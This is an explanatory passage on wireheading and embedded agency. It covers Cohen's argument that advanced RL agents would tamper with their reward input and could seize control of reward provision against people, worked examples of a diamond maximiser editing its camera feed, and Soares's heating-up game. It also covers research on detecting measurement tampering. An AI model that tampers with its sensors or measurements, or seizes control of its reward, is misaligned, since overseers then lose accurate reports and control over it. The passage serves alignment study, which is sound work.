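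In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument. The first four lead to the paper test and its result:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
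4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from tampering to disaster. The fifth is that an agent with enough possible actions could probably gain control over the provision of its reward, even against opposition, and the sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control. The agent would then have a use for every available joule of energy, because more energy could always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids and from people. The conclusion about the piece of paper doesn't depend on these two assumptions.

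The third assumption depends on description length, and Cohen gives a case where it fails. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a very short hypothesis. The alternative has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and somebody who could interfere with the computer, so the program would never consider it worth testing. An agent that works in the real world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal model takes only a few more bits to describe.

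One of the interviewers asked whether designers could put paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those readings don't count, for instance by pressing a special button whenever the paper was there. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt an amended proximal model, in which reward equals the camera's reading unless somebody presses the button. This model is slightly longer, so enough similar measures might make it too complicated for the agent to consider plausible. Cohen would like somebody to find out whether this could work.

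The fourth assumption fails for an agent with a short horizon, which cares only about its next few rewards and so has little time to benefit from what it learns from a test. However, Cohen warns that such an agent might still tamper with the clock that ends its working period.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

A common criticism is that the argument misunderstands reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its actions. Alex Turner argued in a post that reward is not the optimisation target. An interviewer on Hear This Idea explained the idea with dogs. Somebody tests ten puppies from a litter on a trick, breeds from the best performer, and repeats this for many generations. The resulting dogs do the trick very well, but none of them has ever learned that a selection process exists, let alone wanted to do well in it. Similarly, people were selected for leaving descendants,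 but few of them make that their goal.

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what its goal is while it acts. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, can do well in each one only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as information about what it should try to achieve. That observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent may be able to interfere with. Cohen also considers evolution a slow and clumsy optimiser. It could not prepare people for sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can test its programs on situations that haven't happened yet.

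The criticism is a good objection to the claim that training by reward always produces an agent that wants reward. Cohen's video-game player shows that some capable agents must attend to a signal of success, but they may treat the signal as evidence of success without wanting it for its own sake. The criticism doesn't apply to AIXItl, because the sum of expected rewards is written into its decision rule rather than learned through training.

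de Font Reaulx develops the idea of reward as evidence. On this view, a reward signal tells an agent about value in the way that the image on a retina tells it about distance. Suppose an agent thinks an outcome is equally likely to be good or bad, and a reward of 1 normally follows good outcomes with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. After an ordinary reward, it is 90% confident that the outcome was good. If the agent has produced the reward itself, the signal would have been 1 in either case, so its confidence stays at 50%. It disregards the reward as it would disregard an optical illusion whose cause it knew.

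An agent of this kind would learn from the piece of paper only that a camera can be fooled. It treats its reward as an ordinary percept, which a bridge hypothesis connects to something outside the agent. But the designers have to give the agent that hypothesis to start with. If the agent thinks "value" might instead be the number it receives, it has a reason to run Cohen's test again, and it can't work out from the concept of evidence alone which answer the designers intended.

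### Whether the self-world divide is to blame

V_V told Bensinger that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents might not be very fundamental, and objected that wireheading is a general problem of learning from reward. People wirehead too, whatever they believe about souls. They use contraceptives to enjoy the rewards of sex without the descendants that those rewards evolved to promote. When an institution rewards them for meeting a target, they often meet it in ways that defeat the target's purpose.

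Bensinger largely concedes the point, granting that not all wireheaders are Cartesian and that not all Cartesians wirehead. Cai can illustrate the first claim. If the Cai with parts had an accurate bridge from its colours to its sensor tile, and its goal were to receive magenta instead of to make grey tiles, it would be an embedded agent with a strong reason to tamper with its sensor. Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences about its environment, illustrates the second.

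So V_V is right that the immediate cause of wireheading is the goal, but the Cartesian design helps explain why AIXI has such a goal. A designer can write "maximise the reward" once and apply it to every program, whereas "keep the lamp lit" requires a way to find the lamp in each one. Bensinger adds that changing the goal can only partly repair a Cartesian agent, because its hypotheses still leave out some good and bad outcomes.

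Correcting an agent's Cartesian outlook without changing its goal could make matters worse. AIXItl doesn't recognize that it depends on its processor, so it might ruin the processor while rewiring the reward circuit. An embedded agent with the same goal would know which parts not to alter and would defend them, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does once its code is at risk.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends changing the agent's goal so that its utility depends on its model of the environment instead of its percepts. The model then has to be accurate, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. Even an agent with a goal about the outside world can tamper with its sensors if its bridge hypothesis is wrong.

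## A diamond maximiser with a right and a wrong bridge

An agent that wants as much diamond as possible has a goal about the outside world that seems easy to define. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its diamond maximiser has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor that the world can't affect, and meets no other agents like itself. These assumptions set the anvil problem aside and leave the question of how the agent can find carbon atoms in its own model of the world.

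The definition counts the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, even though neopentane is a gas, and leaves out the atoms on a diamond's surface, which have fewer than four carbon neighbours. The agent would therefore prefer one large diamond to many small ones. These oddities hardly matter, since solid diamond still gives the highest count for a given amount of carbon.

### Looking for diamonds inside a program

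Designers can't simply replace AIXI's rewards with a diamond count, because they would have to work out which part of every program represents diamonds, just as they would for the robot's lamp. They know only what a program's output means, since it has to match the webcam data.

The post *universal agents and utility functions* proposes replacing rewards with a utility function that gives a value to every possible history. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen objects that this function still depends only on what the agent sees and does. The function could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties.

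Mennen's own variant relies on the fact that a deterministic program and the agent's actions together settle everything that happens. The utility function *U* can take both as its input, so AIXI's rule for scoring a policy π becomes

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{q}w(q)\;U\big(q,\,y^{\pi,q}_{1:m}\big)$$

where *q* is a program that fits the data, *w*(*q*) is its weight, and *y* is the list of actions that the agent takes up to the last cycle *m* if it follows π and *q* supplies the percepts.

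According to Mennen, this agent is in no danger of wireheading. That is true as long as *U* interprets each program correctly, because a fake picture of diamonds doesn't change the number of diamonds in the program. But *U* has to work out everything that happens in an arbitrary program and how desirable it is. In an extreme example from Arbital, a program predicts the webcam's data by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation does the predicting. To count the diamonds around the agent, *U* would have to find this civilisation, decode its thoughts, identify a concept that resembles "diamond", and rely on the civilisation having already counted them.

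Mennen also describes a problem for an agent that never stops acting. Suppose the agent can wait or collect a reward, and collecting for the first time at step *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, while never collecting is worth nothing. Waiting one more step always offers a little more, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. A diamond maximiser might likewise keep improving its mining equipment and never start to dig. Mennen avoids this by requiring that if successive plans match a given plan for more and more steps, their utilities approach that plan's utility.

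### A bridge that the designers supply

A designer can let *U* find diamonds by allowing only hypotheses that store atoms in a known format. Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXItl whose hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists around 1900 might have described them. Each carbon atom is a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. *U* counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

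Every simulated universe contains a single computer with unlimited computing power, so the agent, AIXI-atomic, knows where it is. It also knows a simple function that converts the simulated photons striking its webcam into webcam data. It updates on its percepts as AIXI does, then chooses the action with the highest expected number of diamond atoms.

Suppose AIXI-atomic can either mine diamonds or hold a good photograph of a diamond heap in front of the webcam. Both might produce the same percepts, but in every simulated universe the photograph is ink and paper, which *U* doesn't count. With this bridge and this goal, AIXI-atomic therefore has no reason to deceive itself with the photograph, and it mines diamonds.

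Assuming a known bridge leaves out a lot of work, as Arbital acknowledges. Somebody has to find the agent in each universe and convert photons into the webcam's format, and the agent never has to learn either step. The function also omits the cable between the webcam and the processor. Suppose a technician plugs a recording into the cable, so that the processor receives images of a room with 1,000 diamonds. Every hypothesis attributes the data to photons at the lens, and AIXI-atomic can't revise its bridge to include the cable, so it has to conclude that matching light reached the lens. It might infer that somebody held up a photograph, or that plugging in the recording created 1,000 diamonds.

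A fixed bridge also does harm when the agent's physics is wrong. The real world isn't made of classical atoms, so the webcam will eventually record experiments that simple atomic laws can't explain. Since AIXI-atomic can consider only atomic universes, its best explanation will be an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. It would place no value on real diamonds, because it would regard them as patterns in the computer's memory. Arbital doesn't claim to know what the agent would do.

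The result would be the same if AIXI-atomic could consider worlds made of quarks but *U* gave them all the same value. Suppose such worlds have a total probability of 0.999 and a fixed value *c*. An action *a* is then worth 0.999*c* + 0.001*u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is the expected number of diamond atoms in the remaining worlds. The first term is the same for every action, so the choice of action depends only on the remaining worlds, despite their total probability of 0.001.

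### Carrying a goal to a new model

People who learn that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, still value their diamonds. They decide that "carbon" meant such nuclei all along. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because new physics raises questions that the old goal doesn't settle. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon.

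An agent could face the same problem long before it discovers new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model everything atom by atom. Switching to a more efficient way of representing diamonds could break its goal just as discovering a new particle could.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a method for small models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action *x*, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, so *A* is a bridge rule. The agent has a utility function for an old model, numbered 0, but now believes a new one, numbered 1. de Blanc looks for a map φ that converts each new state into a probability distribution over old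 ones. A new state is then worth the average utility of the old states that it maps to.

Many such maps exist. de Blanc wants one that depends only on the structure of the models, whatever labels their states have, and that comes close to a perfect match when the models are nearly the same. He therefore also looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that makes the following total as small as possible:

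$$\sum_x\Big[D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)\Big]+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

Here *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they are equal. The terms in the sum compare what happens after an action with what the agent would predict by translating the state into the other model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. The last two terms compare sensor readings.

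His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The map below is the best result from ten runs of a simple search program, each from a random starting point. The last column adds a different goal, standing one step from the right end, to show what happens to a goal about the middle of the corridor.

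| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal of standing at the right end. The translation is less exact in the middle, since no map between four places and five can preserve every step. If the agent is at place 2 in the new corridor and steps right, it arrives at place 3. Translating place 2 into the old model, stepping right there and translating back gives place 3 a probability of only 0.28, and place 4 about 0.72.

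de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves the case of replaced sensors to others. The dependence on *A* could cause trouble for a diamond maximiser. Suppose the new model includes a booth where a screen shows the agent the right end of the corridor. The booth matches the right end in its sensor readings but not in what happens when the agent moves. The map has to balance these against each other, and it might give the booth some of the value of the real place.

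A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. The commenter argues that the definition of diamond is so simple that designers are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which won't work. On this view, an agent that had learned from its percepts what a word refers to could use the same process again after a change in physics. This seems right about how people manage, but it makes the bridge more important. Arbital itself suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures of diamonds. As with the robot's camera readings, the agent then needs a rule for how far back along the chain of causes to look, because if it stops at the picture file, it will count copies of the file as diamonds.

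### Learning the model and the bridge together

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, lets the agent learn both its model and the connection between that model and its observations. During a training period, the agent explores and looks for the program *q*₀ that best combines a short description with a good fit to its history *h*. It then switches to its real goal, which the designers have stated as a description that should match something in the model. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", without knowing how the model will represent John Smith. The agent rarely knows the exact internal states *z* of *q*₀, so it averages over them:

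$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has an environment variable *s* that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct guess of the next value of *s*. It observes *s* unless it turns on a simple delusion box, which makes it observe a value it has chosen instead. This rule is a bridge, and the agent has to discover it. During training, the agent turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, and the observation returns to its earlier value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent concludes that *s* and its observation are different variables.

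Once the agent knows this, it has little reason to use the box. With the box off, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it leaves the box on permanently, it loses track of *s* and averages 0.5. It could use the box on three steps out of four without losing anything, provided it looked each time *s* might have changed.

In Hibbard's other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never observes. This variable repeats the previous value of one it does observe, so an agent that keeps observing can always work out the hidden value. If the agent turns on the box instead, it can still predict the sequence for a while, but a 1% chance of a random change at each step gradually lowers its accuracy, to about 72% after 70 steps and 51% after 350.

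Hibbard offers these examples as demonstrations, not as a proof about all such agents. The description in the goal may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to look, so it has no reason to keep the box off. If designers know nothing about the environment, they can't write a suitable description.

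*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal and compares the agent to somebody watching a film. The viewer's observations don't describe the room accurately, but the viewer uses them to update a model of a make-believe world, which is kept separate from the viewer's model of the real world. To do this, the viewer needs a bridge that distinguishes images on a screen from a view through a window.

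*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, and not on observations that may be deluded. It distinguishes self-delusion from a subtler problem, in which an agent that is still learning its goal shifts the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. For example, a machine that was unsure what its designers meant by "diamond" might arrange to receive evidence that they meant sand. In a private communication reported in the paper, Hibbard said he considered his own utility functions different in spirit from the ones it analyses.

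### A feed that shows 1,000 diamonds

Hibbard's agent leaves the box alone because it has learned the right bridge. Bensinger worried that an agent that hasn't learned it might edit its camera, believing it was editing reality. Bensinger didn't know whether a real Cartesian agent would make this mistake, but a small calculation shows how little confidence in the wrong bridge would be enough to cause it.

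The figures in this example are invented. A diamond maximiser watches a store-room through a camera and has one day left. It can mine, which adds 10 diamonds to the room, or edit the camera feed to show 1,000 more. It gives probability *p* to the bridge "the feed is the state of the room", under which changing the feed changes the room. It gives the remaining probability to the bridge "the feed only reports on the room".

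| Action | If the feed is the state of the room | If the feed only reports on the room | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edit the feed | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000*p* |

Editing the feed yields more diamonds in expectation once *p* exceeds 1%. An agent that is 98% sure of the correct bridge therefore edits the feed, for an expected 20 diamonds, and gets none. Unlike AIXItl, which wants its reward for its own sake, this agent wants diamonds rather than pictures of them, and it would be disappointed to learn that it had only edited the feed.

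The threshold depends on how many diamonds the feed can show. If the feed reports a number, the agent can type in any number, and a display of *N* diamonds lowers the threshold to 10/*N*. Suppose the wrong bridge takes 30 more bits to state than the right one, making it about a billion times less probable. A display of 11 billion diamonds then makes editing the better choice. A penalty on description length therefore can't prevent this editing if the agent's utility grows without limit. Mennen assumes bounded utility because the sums might not converge otherwise, but a bound also helps here. If the agent gains no utility from diamonds beyond the first 1,000, the threshold can't fall below 1%.

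Hibbard's agent would behave differently, because it acts only on its most probable model. With just these two bridges, it would mine until *p* passed one half. It is therefore less vulnerable to improbable bridges, but it also ignores dangers that it considers slightly less likely than not.

### Checking the feed

An agent with more time can find out which bridge is right. Suppose it has ten days, can mine or edit each day, and starts with *p* at 5%. Editing every day has an expected value of 500 diamonds, and mining every day yields 100. But the agent could edit on the first day and then weigh the contents of the store-room. If the feed is the state of the room, the scales will show 1,000 extra diamonds, and the agent can go on editing for a total of 10,000. If not, it mines for the remaining nine days and gets 90. This plan has an expected value of 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 90, or 585.5 diamonds,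 so the agent chooses it.

In reality the scales register nothing new, and the agent ends up with 90 diamonds, having lost one day to the mistake. But being able to check also makes a first edit more tempting. With ten days left, trying the edit once is better than mining throughout whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%.

The check works only if the agent considers both bridges possible. In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, glomerulus pointed out that a capable AI that began with a probability of 0.99 that the sky is orange could correct itself almost at once, but one that gave the truth a probability of zero could never recover. An agent that took "the feed is the state of the room" as an axiom would revise its theory of physics instead of its bridge, like the robot with the reversed bridge. It might decide, for example, that diamonds made by editing weigh nothing.

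The check also works only if the scales' readings reach the agent by a route that the edit doesn't affect. If the readings arrive through the same feed, the agent can edit them too, perhaps believing that this gives the diamonds the correct weight.

People who check an AI system's work also depend on measurements. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of texts to test whether a language model could help detect false measurements. One set consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, for instance because a hard rock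 has replaced it and the protector has rewritten the other two checks. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that recognises whether the diamond is there, using correct labels only for simple programs without tampering. The techniques the researchers tried did better than simple baselines on most of the four sets, but fell short of the best possible performance. This is some evidence that a model which predicts measurements can help people detect false ones. It doesn't show that a trained model would hold a mistaken bridge or tamper because of one, since the researchers wrote the tampering into the examples by hand and the model had no diamonds to protect.

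### What each mistake does to the goal

Scales correct only one kind of mistaken bridge. The table lists several, with the effect of each on a diamond maximiser.

| Bridge | What the agent does | Whether evidence corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| "The feed is the state of the room", as a hypothesis | edits the feed instead of mining | yes, if another sensor reaches the agent by a separate route |
| "The feed is the state of the room", as an axiom | edits the feed instead of mining | no, because the agent changes its physics instead |
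| A fixed link from classical photons to data | works for diamonds outside a supposed simulation | no, because every permitted hypothesis is made of atoms |
| "Things exist exactly when I perceive them" | fakes its percepts and keeps its diamonds in view | only while unexpected percepts still arrive |
| A bridge that may contain any computation | nothing in particular, or something arbitrary | no, because it predicts the same percepts as the truth |

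### A world shaped like experience

An agent that penalises complex bridges too heavily may conclude that only its percepts exist, as Cai could with its coloured patches. A diamond maximiser that concludes this sees no difference between making a diamond and seeming to see one. It doesn't believe there is a store-room beyond the feed, so when it edits the feed to show 1,000 diamonds, it is as sure of the diamonds as it is of its percepts. It also has a reason to leave drawers open, because closing a drawer on 10 diamonds destroys them, as far as it can tell.

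Evidence can correct the mistake if the agent lets other people use the drawers. Suppose a colleague adds or removes diamonds while a drawer is closed, and the agent sees the colleague's order book. An agent that believes diamonds still exist in closed drawers can use the order book to predict what it will find when it opens one. An agent whose hypothesis has no hidden objects is surprised by each new count, unless it adds a law that tracks diamonds nobody can see, which amounts to modelling the hidden contents after all. If each surprise sets that hypothesis back 4 bits relative to the ordinary one, and the ordinary one starts 60 bits behind, the two are level after 15 openings. After 25, the ordinary hypothesis is ahead by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one.

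But the agent may edit its percepts before then. Once every percept shows the same 1,000 diamonds, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their odds stop changing. By acting on its mistake, the agent has cut off the evidence that could correct it, and it has no reason to undo the edit.

A strict definition of diamond could accidentally make this agent pursue real diamonds. A world of patches contains no carbon atoms, so a utility function that counts only carbon atoms counts zero diamonds there whatever the agent does. As with AIXI-atomic and the quarks, the hypothesis then has no influence on the agent's choices, however probable it is. The agent acts on the small remaining probability that atoms exist, and goes mining. A designer can't rely on this, because the same strictness made AIXI-atomic ignore real diamonds, and its effect depends on which hypotheses happen to be false.

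### A world already full of diamonds

A designer who penalises complex bridges too little has the opposite problem. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates it with an apricot, but a diamond maximiser has more reason to care about a universe that is solid diamond. The bridge for this universe can ignore the diamond, simulate ordinary physics, and read the agent's percepts off the simulation, so it needn't list them one by one.

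As an invented example, suppose ordinary physics takes 1,000 bits to describe and the correct bridge takes 50. The solid diamond takes 20 bits, but its bridge takes 1,050 because it has to contain the physics as well. The true hypothesis then totals 1,050 bits and the diamond hypothesis 1,070, so the true one is about a million times as probable. The diamond hypothesis would be 980 bits shorter than the true one if bridge bits were not counted, and 1,020 bits longer if they were counted twice. Observations can't change these odds, because the two hypotheses always predict the same percepts.

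If the agent believed only in the solid diamond, it would have nothing left to do. At odds of a million to one against, the hypothesis is harmless, because it adds the same number of diamonds to the expected value of every action. Variants in which the diamonds depend on what the agent does are more dangerous. One might describe empty space that turns into 10⁴⁰ diamonds if the agent raises its left arm, with the same bridge supplying ordinary percepts throughout. If this variant takes 30 more bits to state than the truth, raising the left arm is worth about 10³¹ expected diamonds. In another variant, raising the right arm produces just as many diamonds. If that variant takes one bit more than the left-arm one, raising the right arm is worth half as much, so the agent raises its left arm when it should be mining.

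When no diamonds appear, the agent learns nothing, because its bridge hypothesis gave it no reason to expect to see them. A bound on utility would help. If the agent placed no value on diamonds beyond the first million, the left arm would be worth about a thousandth of a diamond and the agent would mine. But the designer would then have to accept an agent with no reason to make more than a million diamonds.

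The alternative is to exclude such bridges from the start. In reply to glomerulus, Bensinger argued that an AI may need a narrower range of hypotheses than people have, because its designers must be able to check its prior before they switch it on. He didn't think strange hypotheses would do much harm if they had reasonable priors and reasonable bridge rules. The solid diamond shows how important that condition is. A designer might require every bridge to read its percepts off the world model instead of computing them from scratch, but this requirement is hard to state precisely. For example, a bridge could read the state of one atom of the diamond, discard it, and simulate ordinary physics as before.

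## Soares's heating-up game and the attempt to state the problem exactly

A rule that excluded such bridges would be one part of a full definition of what it takes to learn well from inside the world. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares asks what else the definition would have to contain. He wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose short announcement *New report* lists it as the fifth of six reports on the institute's research agenda. Soares wants to define a test that gives any learning program a score, rather than propose a better agent. He starts from two existing tests for agents outside their environment.

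### Two games for an agent outside the world

Each test is a game with a set of environments, a rule for scoring play in each one, and weights for adding up the scores.

In Solomonoff's game, an environment is any program *M* that prints bits. Before each bit, the agent *A* states a probability *A*ₜ that the bit will be 1. If *M*ₜ is the bit that arrives, the score is

$$S_M(A)=\sum_t\big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

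At each step, only one of the two terms counts, the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual bit. The agent scores 0 if it was certain of the right bit, and loses one bit of score if it gave that bit a probability of 1/2. Its total score is the sum of *S_M*(*A*) over all environments, each weighted by 2^(−ℓ(*M*)).

The best strategy follows from the formula. Suppose two programs still fit the data, a 3-bit program that prints 1 next and a 5-bit program that prints 0. Forecasting a 1 with probability *p* adds (1/8) log *p* + (1/32) log(1 − *p*) to the total. This is greatest at *p* = 4/5, the shorter program's share of the weight. Solomonoff induction is the ideal player because at every step it gives each possible next bit a probability equal to the share of the weight held by the programs that print it.

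Hutter's game adds actions and rewards, and the rewards in any environment never add up to more than 1. If *R_M*(*A*) is the sum of rewards that *A* receives in *M*, the total is

$$LH(A)=\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}R_M(A)$$

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this total as a universal measure of intelligence, and AIXI shows how to get a high score. Soares has only minor complaints about AIXI as a player, such as its fixed horizon of *h* steps. Suppose pressing a button loses 1 point immediately, gains 10 after *h* steps and loses 100 one step later. AIXI will keep pressing the button, losing 91 points each time, because the 100-point loss is always beyond its horizon when it decides to press.

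### What breaks when the agent moves inside

In Solomonoff's game, every program can serve as an environment because the agent is outside all of them. A test for embedded agents can't use every program, since most don't run the agent. The tester could keep only the universes that embed the agent, but Soares reports that nobody has managed to define embedding. The definition would have to rule out contrived codes under which a rock counts as a robot, much as a prior has to penalise contrived bridges. The set must also include the real universe, whose laws may still surprise physicists. A set of only Newtonian worlds, for example, would exclude it.

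After finding the agent in a universe, the tester must still identify its inputs. In Solomonoff's game, these are defined in advance as the bits on a tape. In a physical universe, the tester might choose the signals on the cable from the robot's camera, but then the robot would get no credit for what it learned by installing a second camera. If the tester instead counts whatever feeds into the robot's updating, the tester again faces the unsolved problem of defining "updating" in physical terms.

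It is also unclear what to reward. Soares asks whether an agent should score better for building sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Under Solomonoff's score, a robot would do better by covering its lens, because constant readings are easy to predict. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent likewise did best by making its box print zeros.

Size is also a problem, because a Solomonoff inductor succeeds partly by being larger than its environment. Limiting it to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn still leaves it too large for any universe it can model. If *t* is 1,000 and the inductor tries 200 programs, it may need 200,000 steps per turn, and a universe that computes the inductor needs at least as many. No program on its list runs for that long, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising *t* to 200,000 doesn't help,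 because the inductor may then need 40 million steps per turn. An embedded agent therefore has to reason about universes that it can't compute.

Finally, the tester would need weights that favour simple universes. Solomonoff's weights apply to programs, and it may be hard to define simplicity for a set of "possible realities" that nobody has yet described.

### The box with a thermometer

Soares uses a small game to show what the existing tests miss. An agent faces a box of ten prizes designed to give each agent only one. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and extremely laborious to reverse. The box also contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes, whatever the agent does.

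The table compares three programs that might play. The middle column is for an environment that rewards only the action, the only kind possible in Hutter's game. The last column uses the rules of the heating-up game.

| Program | Prizes if only the action counts | Prizes in the heating-up game |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs P at once | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses the hash at full speed, then outputs X | 10 | 0 |
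| Reverses the hash with pauses to cool down, then outputs X | 10 | 10, if the pauses are long enough |

The last two programs respond to the same observations with the same actions. Hutter's game defines an agent as a function from observations to actions, so it treats them as one agent and gives them the same score in every environment. Soares points out that whether any program can reach X without overheating depends on the hardware and the surroundings. Hutter's game describes neither the hardware nor its heat.

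AIXItl may do even worse than the program that takes one prize. It tries all its programs in every cycle, whichever action it chooses. If that much computing sets off the thermometer, the box is gone before AIXItl can output P. After a few such games, AIXItl could learn that neither action earns a reward. It couldn't learn that it would have won a prize by computing less, because its hypotheses connect rewards to its actions and not to the computation it uses to choose them.

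### Why not add a heat sensor?

Soares, writing on LessWrong as So8res (2015), announced the report in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* and answered comments there. A reader named benjyhirsch asked why an agent couldn't receive information about its hardware as ordinary observations. Sensors could measure the heat of the computer and add their readings to the input. The agent would then learn which actions led to which temperatures, and if it later took over new cameras and microphones, it would learn to predict the resulting changes in its input too.

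So8res replied that Legg and Hutter's measure has no channel that carries heat from the agent to the environment. With such a channel, a high-scoring agent might succeed at the game, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to, because the measure doesn't test for that ability. AIXItl would almost certainly fail, since it can't consider limiting its computing for a few steps. More generally, he said, there is no set of universes and embedding rule that would let a tester measure agents wherever their physical form matters.

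A temperature can be a percept like any other, but a sensor supplies only the incoming half of the bridge, and the game depends on the outgoing half. A designer could add an action such as "run at half speed for ten steps", and AIXItl could learn what this does to the readings. But it would still evaluate its plans as if running at half speed had no effect on how well it chooses. The designer would also have to anticipate every such channel, and hardware has more of them than people expect. Soares's report mentions a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

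Another commenter, Pentashagon, suggested removing the action channel. AIXI would run on a machine inside the environment, and its computations would affect the world only through side effects such as heat. To earn rewards, it would have to recognise the machine and predict what different computations would do. So8res answered that an AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff inductor, which updates its hypotheses and doesn't try to manage its side effects. He liked the setting better than the agent, because choosing a program for a machine with side effects is one way to pose the embedded problem.

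### Actions that the agent does not take

Even an agent with a perfect model of its heat has to compare P with X, although it will perform only one. AIXI can run an environment program on either action, because the action is an input to the program. If the universe contains the agent and both are deterministic, the universe already fixes the action, and it isn't clear what "if the agent had output X" refers to.

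*Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent proved the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove that much. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

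Even if Soares's box had no thermometer, a similar agent could settle for one prize because it had proved that X would yield none. More computing wouldn't help, because the agent finds the proof through the extra search.

### A score that counts what happens

Soares's second problem concerns goals. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only the rewards that an agent observes, so wireheading can earn a high score. A tester who cares about diamonds has to look at the universe instead. One could write the score that Soares is asking for as

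$$N(A)=\sum_W P(W)\;u_W\big(W[A]\big)$$

where *W*[*A*] is the history of universe *W* with program *A* running at the agent's place in it, and *u_W* counts the diamonds in that history. Soares gives no such formula, and the notation conceals most of the work. The square brackets require an embedding rule for every universe, and *u_W* requires a way to find diamonds in every universe, whether its basic parts are atoms or quantum fields.

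The tester has to settle the embedding rule and the scoring rule together. If the embedding rule is so loose that it finds program *A* running in a lump of solid diamond, under some contrived encoding, then *A* gets credit for the whole lump. An agent's hardware may also contain what the goal counts. If its processor is mounted on diamond to carry heat away, the tester needs a single description of the universe in which those atoms are part of the agent and also count toward its score.

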